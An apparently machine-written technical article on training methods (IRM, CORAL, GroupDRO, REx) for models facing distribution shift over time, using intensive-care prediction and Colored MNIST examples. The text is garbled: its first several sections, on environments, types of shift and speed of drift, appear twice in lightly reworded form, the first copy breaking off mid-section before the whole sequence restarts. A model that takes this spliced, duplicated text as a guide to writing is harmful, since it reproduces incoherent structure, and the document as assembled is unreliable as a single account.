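# IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO under distribution shift that changes over time

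## Environments, drift and the three training objectives

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), correlation alignment (CORAL) and group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) are methods for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, so that it also works on a source absent from training. Researchers introduced them between 2016 and 2019 and at first tested them mostly on images. Dated records can be treated the same way, with each past period as one source and the future as the absent source, but it is less obvious that the methods should work in this case.

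### A hospital model and its later patients

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used the records of adults in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019. They trained neural networks on the data available four hours after admission to predict whether a patient would die within a week, stay more than three further days, go on a ventilator within a day, or develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within a week. They trained some of the networks on 2008–2010 patients only, then tested them, unchanged, on each later group of years.

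The main score was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a patient who develops the condition a higher risk than a patient who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The largest drop was 0.090, for sepsis prediction in 2017–2019. Of 100 people who enter intensive care, about 11 develop sepsis. If staff act on any predicted risk above 10%, the model misses 4 of the 11 and raises 25 false alarms at its 2008–2010 performance. On the 2017–2019 patients, it misses 5 and raises 32. The decline is moderate, but a doctor who relied on the original test results would expect the model to perform better than it does.

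These networks were trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train. ERM pools all the training data and picks the model with the lowest average loss, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It does not use the year in which a patient arrived.

IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO use the year through environments, which are subsets of the data that are each treated as coming from a single distribution. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) list time, location and experimental conditions among the things that can distinguish environments. They also object to shuffling data before training, because shuffling destroys information about how the data change from source to source. In the Boston study, the environments are three-year groups because the database gives only a three-year range for each admission, to protect patients' privacy.

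### What can change

Let P_t be the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y at time t, such as which patients arrive and what happens to them. Temporal shift is change in P_t over time. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tests how models handle this shift by training them on timestamps up to a split date and scoring them on later ones. In its setup, neighbouring timestamps can share a distribution, so a new date does not by itself make a new environment.

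The joint distribution factors in two ways,

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y | x) = P_t(y) · P_t(x | y),

and the usual names for types of shift depend on which factor moves.

Covariate shift is a change in P_t(x) while P_t(y | x) stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) gives the example of a city hospital that acquires rural primary-care practices, which changes its mix of inpatients. This is covariate shift as long as patients with a given record face the same risk as before.

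Label shift occurs when P_t(y) changes but P_t(x | y) stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained on data with 0.1% pneumonia cases. In January, the model suddenly labels 5% of patients as positive. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more people have it.

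Concept drift is change in P_t(y | x), the label's dependence on the input. For example, a positive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is now weaker evidence of a heart attack than it once was. Finlayson and colleagues explain in the supplement to their letter that older tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive ones can be positive in a variety of settings.

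These definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x), so label shift generally changes P(y | x) as well. Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a cough has a 0.8% chance of having it. When 5% have it, the chance is about 30%. The rates of coughing with and without pneumonia are the same in both cases, but the relation that a classifier learns, from cough to pneumonia, is very different. This matters particularly for IRM, which looks for a relation of the form P(y | x) that stays the same.

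Usage of "concept drift" also varies. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, follow a common convention and apply the term to any change in the joint distribution, calling change in P(y | x) "real" drift and change in P(x) alone "virtual" drift. The narrower sense, which covers only change in P(y | x), is more useful for judging the three objectives. A model can in principle stay accurate on new kinds of patient if the relationship between record and outcome still holds, but a model with one fixed rule cannot be right both before and after that relationship changes.

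Real records can contain several types of shift at once. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) analyzed admissions to the same Boston hospital for 2008–2019. They found both covariate shift and concept drift around the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, successive versions of the international diagnosis codes, but no label shift for death in hospital. Privacy rules blur the records' dates by up to a year, which could make the break look sharper than it was, but the main conclusions held when they reran the analysis on three-year groups.

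Even within one hospital, some labels change in frequency over time much more than others. In the cohort of Guo and colleagues, the share of patients who died within a week barely changed, from 7.4% in 2008–2010 to 7.2% in 2017–2019, while the share with long stays rose from 29.8% to 35.2%. A method may therefore handle the shift for one label but not for another.

### How fast it changes, and whether it comes back

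Change can be gradual. The spread of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, slowly made models of cardiovascular risk less accurate, according to the supplement by Finlayson and colleagues. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) pointed out early on that "gradual" can mean either a period in which old and new patterns coexist and the new one takes over, or a long run of steps that are each too small to notice. Some writers use "gradual" only for the first and call the second incremental drift.

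Change can also be sudden. In insurance claims from over 18 million adults, the prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories abruptly rose or fell by more than 20% when American hospitals moved to ICD-10. The best-known case is a sepsis alarm from the software company Epic Systems. The University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April 2020, and Finlayson and colleagues attributed its false alerts to the pandemic, which had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. I would not treat every extra alert as an error, though.

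## Environments, drift and the three training objectives

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), correlation alignment (CORAL) and group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) are ways to train a machine-learning model on data from several sources, such as hospitals or cameras, so that it also works on a source absent from training. Researchers introduced them between 2016 and 2019 and at first tried them mostly on images. The methods can also be applied to dated records by treating each past period as a source and the future as the absent source, though it is less obvious that they should still work in this setting.

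### A hospital model and its later patients

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used the records of adults in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019. They trained neural networks on the data available four hours after admission to predict whether a patient would die within a week, stay more than three further days, go on a ventilator within a day, or develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within a week. They trained some of the networks on 2008–2010 patients only, then tested them, unchanged, on each later group of years.

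The main score was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The largest drop was 0.090, for sepsis prediction in 2017–2019. Of 100 people who enter intensive care, about 11 develop sepsis. If staff act on any predicted risk above 10%, the model at its 2008–2010 performance misses 4 of the 11 and raises 25 false alarms. On the 2017–2019 patients, it misses 5 and raises 32. The decline is moderate, but a doctor relying on the original test results would overestimate how well the model now performs.

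These networks were trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train. ERM pools all the training data, regardless of the year each patient arrived, and picks the model with the lowest average loss, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is.

IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO use the year to define environments, which are subsets of the data treated as coming from a single distribution. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) list time, location and experimental conditions among the things that can distinguish environments. They also object to shuffling data before training, because it destroys information about how the data change from source to source. The Boston study uses three-year groups as environments, largely because the database gives only a three-year range for each admission to protect patients' privacy.

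### What can change

Let P_t be the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y at time t. In patient data, for example, it describes which patients arrive and what happens to them. Temporal shift is a change in P_t over time. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi et al., 2022) tests models under this shift by training them on data up to a split date and scoring them on later data. It allows neighbouring timestamps to share the same distribution, so a new timestamp is not necessarily a new environment.

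The joint distribution factors in two ways,

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y | x) = P_t(y) · P_t(x | y),

and the usual names for types of shift depend on which factor moves.

Covariate shift is a change in P_t(x) while P_t(y | x) stays the same. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a city hospital that acquires rural primary-care practices and so gets a different mix of inpatients. This is covariate shift if patients with a given record face the same risk as before.

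Label shift is a change in P_t(y) while P_t(x | y) stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model whose training data contain 0.1% pneumonia cases. In January, it suddenly labels 5% of patients as positive. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but more people have it.

Concept drift is change in P_t(y | x), the label's dependence on the input. For example, Finlayson and colleagues explain in the supplement to their letter that older tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, came back positive almost only after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive tests can be positive in a variety of settings. A positive result in the record is therefore weaker evidence of a heart attack than it used to be.

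These definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x), so label shift generally changes P(y | x) as well. Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a cough has it with probability 0.8%. When 5% have it, the probability is about 30%. Pneumonia patients cough at the same rate in both cases, but the relation that a classifier learns, from cough to pneumonia, has changed. This matters particularly for IRM, which depends on finding a relation from features to label that stays the same.

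The term "concept drift" is also used in different ways. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, follow a common convention and apply it to any change in the joint distribution, calling change in P(y | x) "real" drift and change in P(x) alone "virtual" drift. The narrower sense, which covers only change in P(y | x), is more useful for judging the three objectives. A model can in principle stay accurate on new kinds of patient if the rule from record to outcome still holds, but no fixed model can be right both before and after that rule changes.

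Real records can contain more than one type of shift. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) analyzed admissions to the same Boston hospital for 2008–2019. They found both covariate shift and concept drift around the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two versions of the international diagnosis codes, but no label shift for death in hospital. Privacy rules blur the admission dates by up to a year, which could make the break look sharper than it was, but the main conclusions held when they reran the analysis on three-year groups.

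Even within one hospital, some labels change in frequency over time more than others. In Guo and colleagues' cohort, deaths within a week barely changed (7.4% of patients in 2008–2010 and 7.2% in 2017–2019), while long stays rose from 29.8% to 35.2%.

### How fast it changes, and whether it comes back

Change can be gradual. According to the supplement by Finlayson and colleagues, the spread of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, slowly made models of cardiovascular risk less accurate. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) pointed out that "gradual" can mean two things. Old and new patterns may coexist while the new one takes over, or the change may happen through a long series of steps that are each too small to notice. Some writers use "gradual" only for the first meaning and call the second incremental drift.

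Change can also be sudden. When American hospitals moved to ICD-10, the prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately shifted by more than 20% in insurance claims from over 18 million adults. In a better-known case from April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm made by the software company Epic Systems. Finlayson and colleagues attributed the spurious alerts to the pandemic, which had altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, though. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that more than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, and that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources.

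In recurring change, an old pattern returns, as influenza does every winter. Last winter's records may then be a better guide to next winter than last summer's. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FreKoo++* that most methods for predicting on future data assume small, smooth steps and so miss such cycles. Relying on the cycle is also risky. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches, relied too heavily on simple seasonal trends and completely missed the H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow the usual seasonal pattern.

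The pattern of drift limits what a model can learn from past data. A slow trend is visible across the training periods, as is a cycle if the data cover at least one full repetition. A sudden break after the last training date does not appear in the training data.

### A later year is not another hospital

Epic built its alarm on data from 2013–2015, and *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* reports that it performed below expectation on Michigan's 2018–2019 patients, before the pandemic. Since the model came from a vendor, the hospital may have differed from those in the training data as much as the years did. Shift between hospitals and shift over time are distinct problems that often occur together.

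Domain generalization means doing well in environments absent from training, and its standard examples are places. In one task from *Wilds* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, a model learns to spot tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. *Wilds* says that training and test domains in such problems are typically similar, since the task would otherwise be hopeless. This is often fair for hospitals, because any of them could have been the one left out, and there is no particular reason for that one to be the most extreme. A researcher can also simulate the test by leaving out each hospital in turn. The same is true of image styles, since someone who trains on cartoons and tests on photographs could have gathered a few photographs on the same day.

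A model is always used on data from after its training periods, so under drift it may have to extrapolate. Suppose the share of patients on some drug was 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive periods and will be 40% in the next. Reweighting the past periods can give a population with at most 30% on the drug. Leaving out the middle period tests interpolation, and even leaving out the latest one tests only whether the model would have handled the change from 20% to 30%.

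Arjovsky and colleagues aim for good performance on environments that are unseen but related to the training ones. When the unseen environment is a later year, success depends mostly on whether that year is related to the training environments. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) argue in *Temporal Generalization* that without access to the future or strong assumptions about how the data-generating process evolves, the future can be arbitrarily different.

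Time periods have an order, unlike a set of hospitals, and Yao and colleagues suggest that models might learn from past trends and extrapolate them. Researchers now call this problem temporal domain generalization. Yu and colleagues define it as learning from a chronological sequence of past domains and predicting on a later one without access to any of its data.

### What the three objectives do

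IRM trains a model to compute features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. It holds the relation between features and label fixed and guards against spurious features, which predict the label in some environments but relate to it differently in others.

CORAL adds a penalty when the covariances of a network's features differ between environments. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) built this penalty into the training of neural networks. It holds the covariances fixed across environments without using labels, and it guards against changes in the inputs that would otherwise carry through to the features.

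GroupDRO, as defined in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019), minimizes the loss in the training environment where it is highest, rather than the average loss over all the data. It does not require anything to be the same across environments, and it guards against a test population that resembles the worst past period or a mixture of past periods.

None of the three objectives uses the order of the periods. Swapping the labels on 2008–2010 and 2014–2016 would leave the training problem unchanged, so the objectives can't use a trend to anticipate the next period. Each relies on the future resembling the past in the particular respect it controls, which is risky. For example, if fever had predicted bacterial sepsis equally well in every period up to 2019, IRM would not have penalized its use in a sepsis model before the pandemic.

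### What counts as success

Guo and colleagues trained an ERM model on data from 2008–2016, the same years they used for IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO, and call it the fairest comparator. If an objective does no better than this ERM model on 2017–2019 patients, splitting the training data into periods has not improved on pooling it.

The other comparison, with a model trained on more recent data, suggests how much there is to gain. In Boston, ERM trained on 2017–2019 patients beat ERM trained on 2008–2016 patients by up to 0.071 AUROC when both were tested on other patients from 2017–2019. The newer data did not always help in predicting death and ventilation. The recent model's performance is not a strict upper limit, because it was trained on fewer than half as many patients. A hospital could not have had this model in time, because training it requires outcomes from the same period. The comparison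 also depends on the metric. With the sepsis alarm set at 10% risk, the recent model raises 23 false alarms per 100 patients, compared with 29 for the 2008–2016 model, but misses 4 cases instead of 3.

A deployable version is the latest model available before the test period begins, which Madaan and colleagues use as their baseline. On news summarization, they report that a model not updated after training had 30% higher perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on later months than one updated regularly. An objective that beats ERM on old data but does worse than a routinely updated model may still be worth having where updates are expensive or new labels arrive slowly.

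The drop in performance from past to future is a poor substitute for either comparison, because a model that predicts equally badly in 2010 and 2019 shows no drop.

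## Invariant risk minimization: how it searches for a stable predictor

IRM assumes that a feature that predicted the label in the same way in every past period is more likely to keep doing so than one whose relationship to the label changed. ERM cannot use this assumption because it pools data from all periods, which hides those changes.

### The two-level problem

Arjovsky and colleagues split a model into two parts. A feature extractor Φ turns the input x into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write R_e(w∘Φ) for the average loss of the combined model in environment e. IRM then solves

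minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes R_e(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every training environment e.

The first line is ordinary training, and the second restricts which features the model may use. Suppose a hospital uses 2008–2010 and 2011–2013 as two environments, keeps Φ fixed and retrains only the classifier, once on each period. The constraint holds if neither retrained classifier beats the shared one. If a different weight on some feature would work better in the second period, Φ has to drop or transform that feature. Each constraint contains its own minimization, so the problem has two levels and is very hard to solve directly.

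For the usual losses (squared error and cross-entropy), the best classifier outputs the average label at each feature value. The constraint therefore requires E[y | Φ(x) = h] to be the same in every environment where h occurs. With a yes/no label, the average determines the whole distribution, so label and environment are independent given the features. Once a doctor knows Φ(x), knowing the year of admission does not improve the prediction. For other labels, the condition is weaker than independence, since the spread of y at a given feature value may change between environments as long as its mean does not.

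In dated records, the condition does not constrain feature values that occur in only one period, such as a new diagnosis code. A model that ignores its input can fail the condition because the average label may change over time, as it did in the Boston cohort, where the share of long stays rose over the years. In that cohort, only features that account for the rise could satisfy the condition exactly.

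### Why causes should be stable

The motivation comes from causal modelling, and Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate it with three variables. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2:

X1 = noise with variance σ²

Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

For example, let X1 be a patient's exposure to a virus, Y the severity of the infection and X2 the patient's temperature. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs is 0.09·X1 + 0.91·X2 in the first environment and 0.05·X1 + 0.95·X2 in the second. The best weight for X2 alone also changes, from 0.95 to 0.98. The best weight for X1 alone is exactly 1 in both environments, so X1 is the only useful feature that meets IRM's condition.

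ERM puts nearly all its weight on temperature (X2) because it tracks severity very closely in the training data. If the ward starts giving every patient a fever-reducing drug, the ERM model fails, while a model that uses exposure predicts as well as before.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that, in models of this kind, a predictor is invariant across all valid environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label. A valid environment may change the inputs in almost any way and may change how noisy the label is, but it must not change the average label given its causes. If a better treatment makes the same exposure lead to milder illness, the causal relation itself has changed, and the theory no longer applies.

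### From the ideal problem to IRMv1

Since the two-level problem is so hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced its constraint with a penalty. The practical version, IRMv1, is

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w=1.0} R_e(w·Φ)‖² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, usually a single number. The term R_e(Φ) is the average loss in environment e, and with λ = 0 the objective is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The w in the second term is a dummy classifier, a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient with respect to w is the rate at which the loss would change if all predictions were scaled up slightly. If the model is overconfident about patients from 2011–2013, shrinking its predictions would lower the loss for that period, so the gradient is nonzero and the penalty is positive. Raising λ puts more weight on reducing these gradients, even if average accuracy falls.

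Arjovsky and colleagues found that a more obvious penalty, the distance between the shared classifier and the best classifier for each environment, can grow as Φ shrinks a spurious feature. If Φ shrinks the feature to a hundredth of its size, the best classifier for each environment multiplies it by a hundred to compensate, which increases the distance. The distance falls to zero only when Φ removes the feature completely, so training gets no signal that it is heading in the right direction. The gradient penalty instead falls smoothly as Φ shrinks the feature. They fixed the multiplier w at 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing any prediction, for example by halving Φ and doubling w.

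A single multiplier is enough if the classifier on top of the features is linear, as Arjovsky and colleagues prove. The price is a much weaker check. With squared loss, the penalty for environment e is zero when

E_e[(Φ(x) − y) · Φ(x)] = 0,

which is one equation per environment. The ideal problem requires the right average label at every feature value. IRMv1 can accept a model that predicts too high at some values and too low at others, provided the errors cancel.

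### Colored MNIST

The experiment that made IRM well known uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped the labels of a random 25% of images, so the shape of the digit gives the right answer at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green to match the resulting label, with exceptions in 20% of images in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the test environment, 90% of images were exceptions, so a model that relied only on colour would be wrong 90% of the time.

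ERM's accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM's was 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test environment. A model given only grey images reached 73.0% on the test, so IRM achieved most of the accuracy possible without colour.

This was a striking result in 2019, but the design suits IRM well because the relation between shape and label is exactly constant, the relation between colour and label reverses, and the two training environments differ clearly. The choice of settings also helped. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the original experiment chose its settings for IRM partly by performance on the test environment. When they reran the task with random settings and squared loss, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM overall. But someone who chose the settings from the training environments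 alone would have got a model worse than one that always outputs zero. Forecasters have to choose settings this way, because they can't tune on next year's data.

### Equalizing the losses instead

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a close relative of IRM called risk extrapolation (REx). Its simpler form, V-REx, minimizes

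Σ_e R_e(Φ) + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m),

where m is the number of environments and β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. A model that relies on a spurious feature does well where the feature is reliable and badly where it is not, so its losses are uneven. Penalizing the variance of the losses pushes such features out, sometimes by making the model worse in its best environment.

The name REx comes from a second form, which minimizes the worst loss over extrapolated environments. Suppose a model's loss was 0.2 in one period and 0.3 in the next. Average loss is linear in the data distribution, so if the distribution changed again by the same amount in the same direction, the loss would be 0.4. When the use of a drug rises from period to period, an extrapolated environment can include the next step of the rise, which no mixture of past periods can. But REx does not use the order of the periods,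 so it guards equally against a fall below the level of the first period.

V-REx reached 68.7% on the Colored MNIST test, again with settings tuned on the test environment. It did better than IRM when Krueger and colleagues also changed the mix of digits or shades between the training environments, which adds covariate shift. IRM helps little with covariate shift alone, because if P(y | x) is the same in every period, the complete input already satisfies IRM's condition and no features need to be removed.

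REx has trouble when some environments are harder to predict than others for reasons no model can fix. In the Boston cohort, a model that used only the rate of long stays would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.61 on the 2008–2010 patients and 0.65 on the 2017–2019 patients, because the outcome moved closer to fifty-fifty. V-REx penalizes this kind of gap, and may reduce it by making predictions worse for the easier period. Krueger and colleagues found that IRM works better than REx when label noise differs between environments.

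Neither IRM nor V-REx clearly outperformed ERM when settings were chosen fairly. On DomainBed, a suite of image benchmarks, Krueger and colleagues chose V-REx's settings using held-out training data and compared its results with published scores for ERM and IRM. All three methods scored about 52% on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST and were within 1.5 percentage points of one another on three datasets of ordinary images.

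### Two noisy bits

Kamath and colleagues found a case simple enough to solve by hand in which IRMv1 does worse than ERM, even with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input consists of two noisy copies of y, called x1 and x2. The copy x1 is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, while x2 is wrong 20% of the time in the first training environment, 25% in the second, and 90% in the test environment.

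By symmetry, the predictors of interest have the form f = w1·x1 + w2·x2. The table shows each method's weights and the resulting loss (half the mean squared error) as the varying bit's error rate changes.

| Method | Weight on steady bit | Weight on varying bit | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
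| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but the predictor they give for it works out at 0.30.)

Solving the ideal IRM problem gives the correct predictor, which ignores the varying bit. The IRMv1 predictor relies on that bit more than the ERM predictor does, and this reliance grows as the penalty weight λ increases.

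The algebra shows why. Let a = 0.8 be the correlation of the steady bit with the label, and let b_e be the correlation of the varying bit in environment e, which is 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The penalty for environment e is zero when

w1² + w2² + 2·a·b_e·w1·w2 = a·w1 + b_e·w2.

This has to hold for both values of b_e. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2·a·w1·w2 = w2, so either w2 = 0 or w1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625. If w2 = 0, then w1 is either 0.8, which gives the ideal predictor, or 0, which gives the useless one. If w1 = 0.625, then w2² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²), so w2 is 0.33 or −0.33.

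The second solution does not depend on the correlation b_e, so it makes the penalty exactly zero whatever the varying bit's error rate, including the test environment's 90%. No additional environment of this kind can rule it out. Adding environments can only change which solution IRMv1 selects, because it selects the one with the lower average training loss. The bad solution has the lower loss whenever the varying bit is wrong less than about 28% of the time. A hospital could add ten more years of data with error rates between 18% and 26% and get exactly the same model. It would get the ideal model only if the average error rate over the training environments were between about 29% and 71%.

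A model can pass the test for stability while relying on an unstable feature. In the first environment, the true average label is 0.95 when both bits are +1, and 0.38 when the steady bit is +1 and the varying bit is −1. IRMv1 outputs 0.96 and 0.29 for these two cases. The first is slightly too high and the second is too low, and the two errors cancel in the penalty's single equation.

The example has limits. All three predictors give the same yes/no answers as the steady bit, so each is right 90% of the time, even in the test environment. They differ only in their confidence, which would still matter to a hospital that acts on any risk above 10%. The bad solution exists only when the steady bit is wrong less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time, so the original Colored MNIST, with 25% label noise, does not have it. When Kamath and colleagues recreated the example with coloured digits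 and the original network, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. The failure was easier to see in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

### How many environments IRM needs

In the two-bit example, the penalty fails. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that the ideal problem can also fail if there are too few environments. In the paper's model, each record combines two groups of Gaussian features. The invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the d spurious features have averages given the label that differ between environments. The model assumes unlimited data from each environment.

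If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d environments, under mild conditions on how they differ. With d or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss generally uses spurious features.

For example, say that a feature has strength s if it averages +s in patients with a condition and −s in everyone else, with the same amount of noise each year. An old diagnosis code has strength 3 in the first year and 2 in the second, while the code replacing it goes from 1 to 2. Neither code is stable, but their sum has strength 4 in both years, so the same classifier on the sum is best in both and IRM keeps it. In general, a weighted sum of d features has d weights to adjust, and each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. It takes more than d different environments to remove all freedom in choosing the weights.

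Dated data rarely come close to this number of environments. The Boston study had three training periods, enough to guarantee success against two spurious features, but a hospital record can contain thousands of codes. An earlier theorem of the same type, by Arjovsky and colleagues, requires about 100 environments for 100 inputs and 10 independent features. They considered it pessimistic, since two or three environments had been enough in their experiments. I think the later result weakens that defence, because it also shows what goes wrong below the threshold.

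*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of the model in which the correlations among spurious features also vary at random between environments. ERM and IRM still need a number of environments proportional to d, but an algorithm that repeatedly discards directions in which the features' covariances differ needs a number proportional only to the logarithm of d. This algorithm uses a fresh batch of environments in each round, and the proof depends on independent random variation between environments, which is unlikely across consecutive years at one hospital.

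For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and switches to the ERM solution everywhere else. They prove that, with many spurious features, almost all training data fall in the first region, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny and the predictor looks nearly perfect. In a test environment far enough from all the training ones, it makes the same predictions as ERM on almost every record. If the spurious correlations have reversed strongly enough, those predictions are nearly always wrong. The results also apply to REx and similar objectives.

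The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but training may not find it. "Far enough" is also a demanding condition. In the simplest version of the theorem, the spurious features must have moved by a root-mean-square average of more than one standard deviation per feature. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. Successive years usually overlap a lot, so for dated data I read the theorem as a warning about sudden breaks more than about slow drift. A new coding system is one such break, and a hospital would most want the protection at those times.

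### When neighbouring years look alike

Slow drift causes a different problem, because the training periods barely differ. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that splitting one dataset into two random halves gives IRM no useful information, since both halves have the same distribution. Neighbouring years can be almost as uninformative.

If the trend in the two diagnosis codes continues for a third year, the old code's strength goes 3, 2, 1 and the new code's goes 1, 2, 3. There are now three environments and only two spurious features, so the theorem's requirement on the number of environments is met. But the sum of the codes still has strength 4 every year. The third year's strengths lie on the line through the first two years' strengths, so they add no new equation, which violates the theorem's mild conditions. Further years of perfectly steady drift would add no new equations either.

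Keeping the sum is sensible as long as one code replaces the other at the same rate. But if staff stop using the old code before the new one has caught up, the strengths might be 0 and 2, and a model trained when they summed to 4 would be badly overconfident.

Small differences are also hard to measure. If a spurious feature is wrong 20% of the time in one year and 21% in the next, the difference reaches two standard errors only with about 13,000 patients per year. Raising λ makes training more sensitive to such differences, but also to noise. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the penalty works and shifted the error rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. When they enforced the penalty strictly, the only remaining solution was to predict zero for everyone.

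The same paper also has a more hopeful result. If the inputs take finitely many values and the distribution follows a sufficiently smooth (analytic) path, then almost any two points on the path, even two similar years, are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant along all of it. This result assumes the ideal problem with unlimited data, so it does not solve IRMv1's problems on real records. It also no longer holds if the path has a single kink.

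Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) measured how the similarity of training environments affects IRMv1 in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. They used a simulation like the three-variable example above, but with five causes and five effects of the label, and moved the two training environments closer together in steps. The true weight on each cause is 1. IRMv1's mean squared error on those weights rose from 0.49 for the most distant pair of environments to 0.80 and then 1.42 for the closest. A model that ignored the causes would have an error of 1.

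The IRMv1 penalty is provably small whenever the training loss is small enough, whatever features the model uses. A large network that fits every past year closely can therefore have a small penalty while relying on spurious features, as long as those features predicted the label in all of those years.

### Recent repairs

As a remedy, Yoshida and Slavakis apply the REx idea to the penalty itself. They compute a squared gradient for each record, average these within each environment, and then penalize either the worst extrapolated average or the variance of the averages along with their sum. In the simulation, penalizing the worst extrapolated average cut the error on the causes from 0.80 to 0.22 for the middle pair of environments. For the closest pair, the error fell only from 1.42 to 1.01, which is still no better than ignoring the causes. The remedy therefore helps least when the environments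 are most alike, which is the case that matters most for slow drift.

On images, the variance version raised IRMv1's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS, which tests transfer between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 75.9%, below plain ERM's 76.7%. The other two image sets were coloured clothing pictures and VLCS, which combines photographs from several collections. None of the tests used time periods as environments.

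When one IRM variant beats another by a few points on Colored MNIST, some of the gain may come from how people trained them. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, compared seven variants on this dataset and found that most earlier work had trained on all 50,000 images at once. Switching to small batches raised the average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4% and shrank the gap between the best and worst variant from 2.5 points to 1.1. They also show that a single test environment can make a model look more invariant than it is, even if that environment is very different from the training ones. For data ordered by date, this is a reason to report results for each later year separately.

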